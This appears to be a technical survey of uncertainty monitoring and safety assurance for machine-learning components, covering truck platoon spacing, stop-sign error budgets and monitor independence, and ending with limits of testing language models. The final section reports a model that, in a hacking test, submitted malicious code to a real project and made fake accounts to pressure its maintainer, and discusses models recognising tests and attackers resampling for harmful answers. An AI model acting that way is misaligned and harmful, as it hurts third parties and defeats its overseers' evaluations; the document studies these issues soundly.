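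When a safety constraint contains several uncertain values, developers can divide the acceptable uncertainty among them. This is valid even if the errors are related, but each value gets a stricter threshold, so supervisors reject more often and selectors choose wider margins. Part of the allowance can also go unused, since one value may not use its full share while another just misses its threshold. Groß and colleagues suggest calculating the uncertainty of the safe distance itself and applying a single threshold. That calculation must account for how the errors are related, a problem they have not solved.

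### How much closer the trucks can drive

In the simulation, both trucks drive at the same speed, between 60 and 80 km/h. The typical friction coefficient is 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.64 on wet asphalt, 0.41 on snow and 0.14 on ice, with intermediate values between them. Dry weather is the most common. The standard deviation of the friction estimate ranges from 0.02 in perfect conditions to 0.075 on ice. The acceptable uncertainty is 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁵ in the half of the driving time when a driver supervises the system. These are the average gaps for an automatic system with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and for a human-like 0.8 seconds:

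| Method | Gap at 0.1 s | Gap at 0.8 s | Average friction assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 14.670 m | 33.350 m | 1.100 |
| Fixed design-time estimate of uncertainty | 13.727 m | 32.407 m | 1.060 |
| Supervisor, fixed threshold | 12.649 m | 31.329 m | 1.011 |
| Supervisor, varying threshold | 12.305 m | 30.985 m | 1.000 |
| Margin selector, fixed threshold | 10.638 m | 29.318 m | 0.922 |
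| Margin selector, varying threshold | 10.364 m | 29.044 m | 0.913 |

The fixed design-time estimate also uses the learned model but assumes the same uncertainty in all weather. It saves less than a metre compared with the worst case, probably because a margin wide enough for ice is far too wide for a dry road. The best runtime method saves 4.3 metres, or 29%. Knowing the current uncertainty accounts for 3.4 metres of that, a 24% reduction from the fixed estimate.

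Using the whole distribution instead of a single value provides most of the gain, shortening the gap by about 2 metres. The varying threshold contributes only about 0.3 metres and is hard to justify at the shorter reaction time. At 70 km/h, a truck covers 10.4 metres in about half a second, so a supervising driver with a reaction time of 0.8 seconds could not brake in time.

With the longer reaction time, the best method still saves 4.3 metres, because friction affects only the leader's braking distance. But the gap is much longer, so the saving is only 13%. Cutting the reaction time from 0.8 to 0.1 seconds saves far more, 18.7 metres, without any friction estimate.

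Groß and colleagues suggest that the 13% reduction in the gap between trucks could increase road capacity by about the same amount under optimal conditions. This estimate ignores the length of the trucks. If each truck is 16 metres long, the road space per truck falls from 49.4 to 45.0 metres, and capacity rises by about 10%.

These gains are in usefulness, not safety. If friction never exceeds 1.1, the worst-case gap cannot be too short, whereas every other method allows a small probability that its gap is too short. The comparison assumes this probability is low enough to make the methods equally acceptable.

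### Is the estimate good enough?

In the simulation, the uncertainty is exactly right because the method receives the same distribution that generates the friction values. On a real truck, it would have to come from data. An uncertainty wrapper would need about 6.9 million independent samples without an error in a single leaf to support a figure of 10⁻⁶ at 99.9% confidence. With the leaf sizes in the traffic sign study, a supervisor would reject every estimate and the truck would always keep the worst-case gap.

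The alternative is to assume a shape for the error distribution and extrapolate to a probability of one in a million. Groß and colleagues justify the normal distribution by the central limit theorem, since many small independent influences add up to roughly normal errors. But this reasoning is unreliable for errors of almost five standard deviations. Under a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common choice for data with occasional large errors, an error of more than 4.75 standard deviations in one direction has a probability of about 0.08%, more than 800 times the one in a million used in the safety argument.

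The simulated model is also very precise. Groß and colleagues assume an error of 0.075 for ice. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, tested eight estimators that use physical models of the car to calculate friction during a drive from acceleration, wheel speeds and other sensor data. In a simulated car, their typical errors (root mean square) were between 0.13 and 0.35. A method that processes the recorded drive afterwards came closer to the assumed precision, with an error of 0.087.

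If the best of the eight had normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.13, the margin with a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded would be about 0.62. Any estimate above 0.48 would then lead to the worst-case value of 1.1, so the trucks could drive closer together only on snow or ice. Groß and colleagues found the same effect in their simulation, where neither method improved on the worst case with an estimate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. *Taxonomy of Safe Uncertainty Handling in the Context of Dynamic Risk Management* (Schleiß, Zafar and colleagues, 2024) likewise identifies precise and trustworthy uncertainty estimates as a major factor in making autonomous systems more useful.

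Ojala's test drive had artificially abrupt changes in friction, which may have made the errors larger than on a uniform motorway. But it also included sharp braking and steering, which make friction easier to estimate. A tyre's maximum grip can generally be estimated only when the tyre is near its limit, so a truck cruising at constant speed provides little information about it.

The stated uncertainties were unreliable too. The true friction should fall within one standard deviation of the estimate 68% of the time. For four of the eight estimators, it did so between 8% and 38% of the time. The other four, which ignore data from gentle driving, reached 88% to 90%, so their stated uncertainties were larger than necessary. These percentages don't measure how often errors of almost five standard deviations occur.

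A camera can assess the road without hard braking. *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (2023) trained a neural network on winter driving images to predict the reading of an optical road sensor, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its typical error was 0.132, and the network also gave a range for each prediction. However, the reading describes how slippery the road surface is, and converting it to a friction coefficient requires information about the tyres, which the follower may not have for the leading truck. The data set contained 4,330 images from 12 days, far too few to support a figure of one in a million.

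A truck's brakes may limit its deceleration before friction does. *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons* (2025) uses a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² for loaded trucks, which requires a friction coefficient of only 0.51. The worst-case coefficient of 1.1 would allow 10.8 m/s². The formula includes the brake limit, but the simulated gaps change even when the assumed friction is around 1, so the simulated leader must have brakes much stronger than 5 m/s² requires. If the leader were known to brake at no more than 5 m/s², a friction estimate would help only on snow or ice.

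Knowing the trucks' braking capability could shorten the safe distance more than estimating the friction. If both trucks in the example brake at exactly 5 m/s², the safe distance is 2.7 metres. If the follower can guarantee only 4 m/s², it rises to 12.4 metres. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) attributes the lower limit on spacing in real platoons to differences between vehicles, particularly in braking capability and friction. The vehicles can also agree on a shared braking limit, as in *Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (2023). The follower then relies on the leader to keep to the limit, and needs less information about the leader's road.

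### Errors that last

An acceptable uncertainty of one in a million applies to a single estimate. If the truck makes ten estimates per second, it will act on a value that is too low about once every 28 hours of driving. Isolated errors hardly matter, because even a follower closing in at 1 m/s gains only 10 centimetres before the next estimate arrives.

Suppose the same error rate comes from faults that last a minute each. The truck would then have one such fault in about 16,700 hours, but the fault would last long enough for the truck to close the gap to the wrong distance. A crash still requires the leader to brake hard before the error ends. The risk of a collision therefore cannot be calculated from the error probability per estimate alone, and Groß and colleagues name the dependence between time steps as an open issue.

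Scarbro and Mangal address sequences of errors with a *shield*, a component that blocks actions that could violate safety. The shield uses the perception component's measured error rates to track which system states are compatible with all observations so far. If the true error rates lie within the measured ranges, every action the shield allows meets a stated lower bound on safety over a limited number of steps. This guarantee holds with high probability over the data used to measure the rates. The method requires a model of the system's behavior with finitely many states and actions.

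### A fallback takes time

When a supervisor rejects the friction estimate, the required gap increases at once, but the follower needs time to widen the actual gap. In the example, a follower that assumes a friction of 0.90 keeps a gap of about 10.7 metres, and after the rejection it needs 14.6. If it drives 1 m/s slower than the leader, it takes about 4 seconds to make up the difference, and it violates the safety constraint until then. Braking harder would shorten this time but could create a hazard for the truck behind. A margin selector can widen the gap gradually as the uncertainty rises, but it can't help if the uncertainty jumps.

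*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore recommends that monitors trigger an intervention before the safety margins run out, allowing for delays in sensing, computation and braking. For the platoon, this means keeping some extra distance for the transition, which uses part of the 4.3 metres.

Groß and colleagues consider only established platoons, in which both trucks drive at the same speed. Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues (2026), in *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway*, study what happens when a slower vehicle joins in front. Their vehicles are identical rail pods that respond almost instantly. If both brake at the same rate b, the follower needs an extra distance of

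(v_F² − v_L²) / (2b)

to lose its excess speed. This is zero at equal speeds. If a pod joins at 10 m/s in front of one travelling at 20 m/s and both can brake at 5 m/s², it is 30 metres. A gap shorter than this is already unsafe when the pod joins, whatever the follower does afterwards. A fallback that dissolves or re-forms a platoon creates such speed differences, so the average gaps in the simulation say nothing about its safety.

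Drivers also need time to understand the situation before they take control, and Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) note in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that today's perception systems may not look far enough ahead to give them that time.

### The cost of false alarms

If the monitor often rejects correct estimates, the system spends much of its time in the fallback. Schneider and colleagues, who work at the same institute as most of Groß's team, acknowledge that uncertainty estimates are frequently so high that they would trigger countermeasures too often.

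Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, measured this cost for an object detector. They used about 2,300 driving images from conditions in which the detector was supposed to be reliable. A miss counted as hazardous if the detector overlooked a stopped car in the vehicle's path. They compared four trained monitors with one that accepted or rejected images at random:

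| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught, share of all images | Hazardous misses not caught, share of all images | Images rejected without a hazardous miss, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses, but only by rejecting more than three quarters of all images. In a car, this would mean constantly asking the driver to take over. Salvi and colleagues prefer their own monitor, which uses human-readable fuzzy rules, because it rarely interrupts the system. But it caught none of the hazardous misses, so in this test it was no safer than having no monitor. Small differences between monitors mean little, because 0.5% of 2,300 images is only about a dozen. The first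 two columns should also add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%.

Schneider and colleagues want a simple, conventionally built mechanism that takes responsibility for safety if the learned components fail. This is difficult to provide for the platoon. Emergency braking would not be enough, because the distance formula already assumes the hardest braking the follower can guarantee. A mechanism that enforced the worst-case gap would be safe, but it would keep the trucks 14.7 metres apart on average and eliminate the entire saving.

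## How are test results and monitoring combined in one safety argument?

Whatever a system does with a runtime estimate, its makers have to show that the remaining errors are rare enough. They usually do this in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that connects a claim, such as "the car stops at stop signs", to its supporting evidence and assumptions. According to Kläs and colleagues, assurance cases for learned models usually quantify only test results and mention monitoring and data quality in words, or not at all. In their stop-sign example, they try to combine all three in one calculation.

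The assurance case has two branches. The developers argue in the first that they have removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable, and show in the second that the error probability is below a target. The first branch matters when the target is easy to meet. For example, a warning system for a small risk that people have always accepted may have a very loose target, and its developers should not stop improving it once they meet it.

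The target comes from a limit on the risk of the whole safety function. One common rule is that a new technical system must not noticeably raise the lowest natural death rate in the population. Another is that automated cars must be safer overall than human drivers. Engineers then work backwards through the ways the system can fail and give each component a share of the limit.

### The stop-sign budget

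In the example, the probability that the recogniser misses a stop sign without any warning must be at most 0.2%, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that this holds. They have 100,000 test images of stop signs. Under the Clopper-Pearson bound, the recogniser passes if it misses fewer than 149 of them, or about 0.15%.

This assumes that the car never leaves the application scope. In practice some use falls outside it, and Kläs and colleagues put this share at 0.05%. As with the scope check of an uncertainty wrapper, the calculation counts all of these cases as failures. If u is the test-set bound and s is the share of use outside the scope, the requirement is

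u(1 − s) + s ≤ 0.002.

With s = 0.0005, the test-set bound may be at most 0.0015 / 0.9995, or about 0.0015, because untested cases take up a quarter of the budget.

A monitor can win some of it back. Suppose the recogniser misses 200 signs in the test and the monitor marks 85 of these outputs as possibly wrong. That is 42.5%, but 200 misses are a small sample, so the developers may claim only the lower Clopper-Pearson limit, which is about 30% at 99.99% confidence. Kläs and colleagues subtract this detection rate d from the factor in front of u:

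u(1 − s − d) + s ≤ 0.002.

The permitted test-set bound rises to 0.0015 / 0.6995, or about 0.0021.

The car can also check its satellite position. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad and that the check detects 99% of those cases, so it removes 49.5% of the out-of-scope term. This raises the permitted bound to about 0.0025. They don't reduce the term for monitors that compare current images with earlier data, because nobody can bound the detection rate of such monitors, but they still recommend using them as a last line of defence.

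The following table shows the budget at each step. The last two columns also allow for wrong labels:

| Included in the calculation | Permitted bound | Misses allowed, roughly | Permitted bound with label errors | Misses allowed with label errors, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| Out-of-scope use added | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| Monitor added | 0.0021 | 161 | 0.0011 | 76 |
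| Location check added | 0.0025 | 192 | 0.0015 | 106 |

The monitor adds about 55 permitted misses. The location check adds about 31, even though it needs no learned component and uses no images.

### What wrong labels cost

If a person overlooks a faded stop sign and labels the image "no stop sign", a recogniser that also misses it is counted as correct. Kläs and colleagues assume that 0.1% of the labels are wrong and that each wrong label hides a miss, so they add 0.001 to the miss rate measured in the test. This uses half the budget and lowers the number of misses allowed in the simple test from 149 to 64. The number falls by more than half because the margin for chance is relatively larger when the counts are small.

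The assumption is pessimistic but has some basis. Images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the recogniser too, so label errors and output errors tend to coincide.

The 0.1% has to be a share of the images that actually contain a stop sign. Suppose a team labels ordinary driving images, 1% of which show a stop sign, and 0.1% of all its labels are wrong. If every wrong label is an overlooked stop sign, then 10% of the stop signs are mislabeled, which is fifty times the budget.

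The rate of wrong labels also has to be estimated statistically. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating it from how often several labellers agree. To show with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.1% of labels are wrong, someone would have to recheck about 9,200 images perfectly and find no errors. Agreement between labellers is weaker evidence, since two people can overlook the same faded sign.

The last two rows of the table allow too little for label errors. They rely on the monitor catching at least 30% of the hidden misses, as it does of the visible ones. But the developers measured that 30% only on visible misses, and hidden misses may be of a different kind. If we assume the monitor catches none of the hidden misses, the permitted bound falls from 0.0011 to about 0.0007 with the monitor, and from 0.0015 to about 0.0011 with the location check.

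### Checking the calculation

The formula with the monitor wrongly subtracts u · d for the misses that the monitor catches. The detection rate applies only inside the scope, so the term should be u · d · (1 − s). The formula therefore slightly overstates the monitor's benefit, which is an error in the unsafe direction, but in the example the difference is only about 3 in 10 million, far too small to matter. The paper also misprints a simplified version of the out-of-scope formula, which as printed would give a failure probability of 99.85%. None of the limits in the table depend on it.

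The confidence level is a more serious problem because the chances of error add up. The budget uses two bounds at 99.99% confidence, one on the miss rate and one on the detection rate, so each has a 0.01% chance of error. If the out-of-scope share, the location check and the label errors each carry the same risk, the five risks total 0.05%, which leaves a joint confidence of 99.95%.

The usual correction is to divide the permitted 0.01% among the five figures, so that each must hold with 99.998% confidence. For the simple test, this lowers the number of misses allowed only slightly, from about 149 to 144. The correction works only for figures that come from counting, because no calculation can raise an expert's estimate to 99.998% confidence.

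The out-of-scope share is such an estimate. Kläs and colleagues would base it on where a fleet has driven, the images it has recorded and how often signs have changed, but they say data alone will usually not be enough. They ask that expert estimates be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. It is hard to see how an expert could show this. The expert may have good reasons for saying 0.05%, but would need a long record of similar estimates to show that only one in 10,000 is too low.

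The result is very sensitive to the share of use outside the scope. If that share is 0.1%, the permitted test-set bound without a monitor falls from 0.0015 to 0.001. At 0.2%, the permitted bound is zero, and even a perfect recogniser would fail. Kläs and colleagues model the share as growing over time, because the roads gradually become less like the test images. Such an argument therefore holds only for a limited time, after which the developers need new test data or a better scope check.

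### Counting the failures that get through

Another difficulty is that the recogniser in the example would fail the test. Its 200 misses are what a miss rate of 0.2% would produce on 100,000 images, but the highest limit in the table is about 192. The example therefore bases the credit for the monitor on more failures than a successful test could contain.

The correction is small here. If the recogniser misses 156 signs and the monitor catches 66 of them, nearly the same share as before, the developers can claim a detection rate of 28% instead of 30%. Without the location check, about 156 misses are allowed, so the recogniser barely passes.

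The difficulty grows as the recogniser improves, because developers can measure the monitor's detection rate only on signs that the recogniser misses. If the recogniser misses 20 signs and the monitor catches 8 of them, the developers can claim a detection rate of only about 8% at 99.99% confidence. If the recogniser's true miss rate is 0.02%, they would need about a million images of stop signs to collect 200 misses. They could produce more failures by adding blur or rain to images, but the monitor might catch those more easily than the failures that occur on the road.

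A simpler way to use the same test is to run the recogniser and the monitor together and count the misses that the monitor doesn't mark. Dividing this count by the number of images gives the rate of accepted errors per demand, as used in selective prediction. In the example, the monitor marks 85 of the 200 misses, so 115 get through. With 115 errors in 100,000 images, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on this rate is 0.0016 at 99.99% confidence. Bounding the two rates separately gives a looser bound of 0.0018, because the miss rate is at most 0.00258 and the monitor lets through at most 70% of misses.

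With the location check, the out-of-scope term is about 0.00025. If the developers count unmarked misses directly, the total failure probability is then at most 0.00186, which meets the target of 0.002. If they combine separate bounds, the same test results give an upper bound of 0.00206, which exceeds the target. The direct count also loses less joint confidence because it uses one statistical bound instead of two.

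The direct count is valid only if the developers fix the monitor's threshold before they look at these images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the thresholds at which monitors intervene often come from testing, because a specification alone cannot determine them. Choosing the threshold by testing therefore requires a separate set of images. The test images must also come with everything the monitor measures in the car, such as rain sensor readings, which an ordinary collection of photographs doesn't contain.

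Separate rates are still useful for showing which component needs work. Developers also like them because they seem reusable. If only the recogniser changes, developers may be inclined to keep the monitor's old detection rate and measure only the new recogniser.

### When the model and its monitor fail together

Reusing the rate can give badly wrong results. Suppose a recogniser misses 100 signs in a test, 60 because of rain and 40 because of stickers on the signs. The monitor has a rain sensor and catches 90% of the misses in rain but only 10% of those caused by stickers. It therefore catches 58 of the 100 misses and lets 42 through.

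The developers then retrain the recogniser on rainy images, and the misses in rain fall from 60 to 10. Of the 50 misses that remain in total, the monitor catches 9 in rain and 4 caused by stickers, so 37 get through. Its detection rate has fallen from 58% to 26%, although nobody changed the monitor. Developers who still assumed the 58% rate would expect only 21 misses to get through.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, observed this effect in a simulated car. They trained a neural network to drive by trial and error and saved five versions of it during training. A separate monitor used conventional code and a laser scanner, which the network did not use, to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. The researchers drove each version through 2,400 scenarios, with four levels of traffic, and recorded the crashes. They then replayed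 each crash with the monitor switched on for the last two seconds before impact, to see whether it would have braked in time.

These are the results for the two best versions, in ordinary traffic and with twice as many vehicles:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
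| Ordinary | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. This is worse than in the sticker example, where the total still improved. Removing failures that the monitor would have caught cannot make the car less safe, so version 5 must also have got into more of the situations that the monitor could not resolve.

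The car crashed 0.174 times per kilometre with version 5 and the monitor, averaged over all four levels of traffic. Combining version 5's crash rate without the monitor and the share of crashes that the monitor had prevented for version 2 gives an estimate of 0.107, which is 39% too low. Terrosi and colleagues call it illusory to hope that the two parts can be assessed separately, and conclude that developers have to retest the whole combination after every change to the learned component.

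The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to its size in real vehicles. The setup also prevented the monitor from causing crashes, for example by braking suddenly in front of another car. Terrosi and colleagues present the study as proof that the effect can occur, not as evidence that it is common. Showing that it can occur is still enough to undermine a safety argument that assumes it does not.

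The monitor was also independent in the usual engineering sense, with its own sensor and no learned component. The general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, requires this kind of separation. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), developers have to show that the learned component and the monitor are sufficiently independent, and find and remove causes that could disable both and failures that could spread from one to the other. They can then treat the learned component as not safety-related, and the monitor has to meet the full safety requirement instead.

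This works if a simple monitor can recognise every dangerous situation by itself, but a monitor that catches 30% of missed stop signs falls far short of that. Separate hardware doesn't make two failures statistically independent either, since dense fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. If the monitor is itself a learned model, it may also share gaps in its training data with the model it monitors. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) says it is unclear how much independence is possible between models whose data come from a common source.

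Multiplying the rates at which individual monitors miss errors sometimes gives a good estimate of their combined miss rate. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the three monitors alone let through 77%, 80% and 80% of the network's errors. If they had acted independently, together they would have let through 49% of the errors, or 10.0% of all images, slightly below the measured 10.5%. The match was probably close because the monitors look at different things, but the researchers had to run all three on the same images to confirm it.

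A similar warning applies to an assurance case as a whole. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes that different kinds of evidence for a claim may not be independent. If developers calibrate a test and a monitor with the same mislabelled images, the two will agree and can both be wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that evidence may be valid for different conditions. A formula should therefore not combine a miss rate from all German streets with a detection rate from motorways.

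### Updating confidence during operation

The figures in a budget can become wrong after release, so some researchers connect the assurance case to data from operation. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, provides for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with a threshold, each attached to a claim in the assurance case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt. Some indicators, such as the number of low-confidence outputs, give early warning, while others count harm that has already happened, such as accidents. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes software that links monitors to claims in this way, so that monitoring results can strengthen, weaken or reopen a claim.

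According to *CUBICS*, most such monitors report only whether a limit has been violated, not what the violation means for a failure probability. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, therefore proposed updating confidence numerically at runtime. Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites. Before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. In subjective logic, this gives a belief of 0.9558 that the claim about its performance holds, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The researchers then increased the uncertainty to allow for flaws in the test data.

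During operation, a monitor examines ten images at a time. An image counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Simply adding these results to the old counts would leave the belief almost unchanged. One violation in ten images would lower it from 0.9558 to about 0.9555, because the 2,440 cones from the test outweigh the new result.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues wanted violations to have an immediate effect. Their rule first adds the new evidence, which lowers the uncertainty. It then moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief calculated from the ten images. With one violation, that disbelief is 1/12. If the rule moves this share of the belief, the belief falls to about 0.88. Images without violations raise it again only gradually. The researchers say that this is not a Bayesian update and that they prioritized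 a quick response over an exact probability.

The rule was tested in a driving simulator. In one scene the network missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. By the end of the scenario, both uncertainty and belief were lower than at the start. In a drive without violations, belief rose. After a short drive at night, considerable uncertainty remained because there were too few images. The rule therefore behaves as intended, but the experiments don't compare the resulting belief with the network's true performance.

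The two probably differ. A network that missed 40% of the cones in every image would never cause a violation, so confidence in a claim based on 96% recall would keep rising. The monitor also counts an image without cones as a success, so confidence in the cone detector could rise while the car drives where there are no cones. A stricter threshold and a rule that skips images without cones would reduce both problems.

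The method also assumes that each group of ten images is independent of the next, although neighbouring groups may show the same cones. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues plan to model this dependence. The monitor needs the true positions of the cones, which the simulator supplies, but a car on the road would need another way to check its detector.

The updated belief is useful as an alarm. When it falls, a fleet operator could restrict where the cars drive, and engineers could collect more images from those conditions. To avoid overreacting, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop lasts for a minimum number of observations. But the belief is not an error bound with a confidence level, so it can't replace the test-set bound in a budget like the one for stop signs.

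For that budget, the out-of-scope share is easier to keep up to date than the miss rate, because satellite positioning data shows how much a fleet drives abroad without anyone having to label images. If the share is twice the estimate, the developers can enter the new figure and immediately see whether the claim still holds.

### What standards and the law require

No major standard prescribes a calculation like this one. IEC 61508 comes closest, since it sets numerical targets for whole safety functions. According to Kläs and colleagues, these targets are a maximum failure rate for functions that work continuously, such as collision avoidance, and a maximum failure probability for functions that act only on demand, such as a manual emergency shutdown.

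These targets are far stricter than the one in the stop-sign example. For a function that is needed more than once a year, the least demanding of the standard's four safety levels allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. A car that meets one stop sign per hour and misses 0.2% of them without warning would have 2 × 10⁻³ such misses per hour, 200 times that limit. The rest of the car would have to prevent at least 199 out of 200 of these misses from becoming dangerous, and the same doubts about common failures would apply to that figure.

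In a February 2024 talk, Bondavalli (2024) listed among the open questions which safety metrics developers should measure and what numerical criteria they should meet. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence for road vehicles, appeared that December. It covers safety requirements for AI components, data quality, protective measures in the system's design, testing and the evidence for an assurance argument, but leaves the manufacturer to set the error probability for a particular component.

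The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along with guidance for learned models. EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs its function reliably within a declared operating domain, and for a clear link between that evidence and the aircraft's safety assessment. Applicants have to explain how they selected and labelled their data and why the data are representative. Tests should cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. After release, operators need a way to detect declining performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system.

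Much of the regulatory guidance is still in preparation. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and opened the third issue of its guidance for comment in June 2026. It has also managed a research project for the European Commission on how to show that data are representative and how to guarantee performance on new inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA sets high-level objectives but says little about how to turn assumptions about the whole system's operation into evidence about a neural network.

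The EU's AI Act, which applies to many industries, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probability thresholds defined beforehand. Their data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions for use, and collect performance data throughout the system's life. The Act does not specify an error probability, a confidence level, or how to combine test results and monitoring to support one claim.

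These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Even then, the Act will not apply directly to most of the systems discussed here. For cars and aircraft, the EU must take into account the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight when it writes detailed rules under its vehicle and aviation laws. EASA's proposed specifications are the first step for aircraft. For machinery, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the existing machinery law under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The maker of a stop-sign recogniser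 will therefore find its binding duties in the vehicle approval rules, and will still have to choose and defend its own error budget.

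## What if no test set can represent how the model will be used?

The makers of a stop-sign recogniser can at least list the conditions on German streets and estimate how common each one is, but no such list exists for a general-purpose language model. People ask it for recipes, legal advice and computer code, and as an *agent* it also runs programs, browses the web and sends messages. The mix of requests keeps changing, some people look for requests that make the model fail, and recent models can often tell when someone is testing them. Any of these can make a test-set bound irrelevant to the failure rate in use.

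### Requests that keep changing

The closest thing to a representative test set is a sample of requests from past use or from a trial with a small group of users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such data miss changes over time, and that users may try a model in new settings because of its new capabilities. New settings are a worse problem than ordinary drift, because developers have no old results from them to reweight.

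An agent's inputs also depend on its own actions. When it runs a command, its next input is the output of that command. If retraining leads the agent to choose different commands, it reaches situations that no recorded test contains, even if its users make the same requests.

The scale of use would be a problem even if the test set were perfectly representative. Test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while language models in use process billions a day. After 1,000 test requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At a billion requests a day, that would allow three million daily failures.

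### Requests chosen to cause failures

Suppose one request in a million makes a model give dangerous instructions. A test with 100,000 random requests has a 90% chance of containing none of these, and the developers can then correctly bound the failure probability for random requests at 0.003%. But someone who wants the instructions tries variations until one works and then uses it every time, so their success rate is close to 100%.

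Adding an allowance for the mismatch between test and use doesn't help against an attacker. The requests that work make up one in a million test requests but nearly all of the attacker's, so the allowance would be nearly 1 and the bound useless. Thresholds that let a language model decline uncertain questions also depend on the calibration data matching the data in use.

An attacker can also succeed by repeating a request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, an attacker who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

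Before release, developers can search for requests that make the model fail. According to Jones and colleagues, these searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss others because developers search the wrong kinds of requests. A search that finds no failures is therefore some evidence of safety, but it gives no upper bound on the failure rate.

### Models that recognise a test

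In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the institute deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reports that no real-world harm resulted.

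The institute published its full investigation in October, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a model works on a difficult hacking exercise and could attack an uninvolved third party to get further. They simulated everything outside the model, so no attack could reach a real target. These are the results for five models from Anthropic (Mythos and Opus) and three from OpenAI (GPT):

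| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
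| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. In their reasoning before acting, they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect their limits. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models may just be better at recognising the test.

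A bound can be much weaker if the model recognises that it is being tested. For Opus 5.5, 300 runs without an attack give a 95% bound of 1.0% if the runs are independent, or 3.0% if each scenario counts as one trial. Suppose a model recognises the test in 270 of 300 runs and behaves well whenever it does. Only the other 30 runs are evidence about its behaviour in use, and 30 runs without an attack give a bound of 9.5%. If it recognises the test in every run, the test gives no bound on its behaviour in use.

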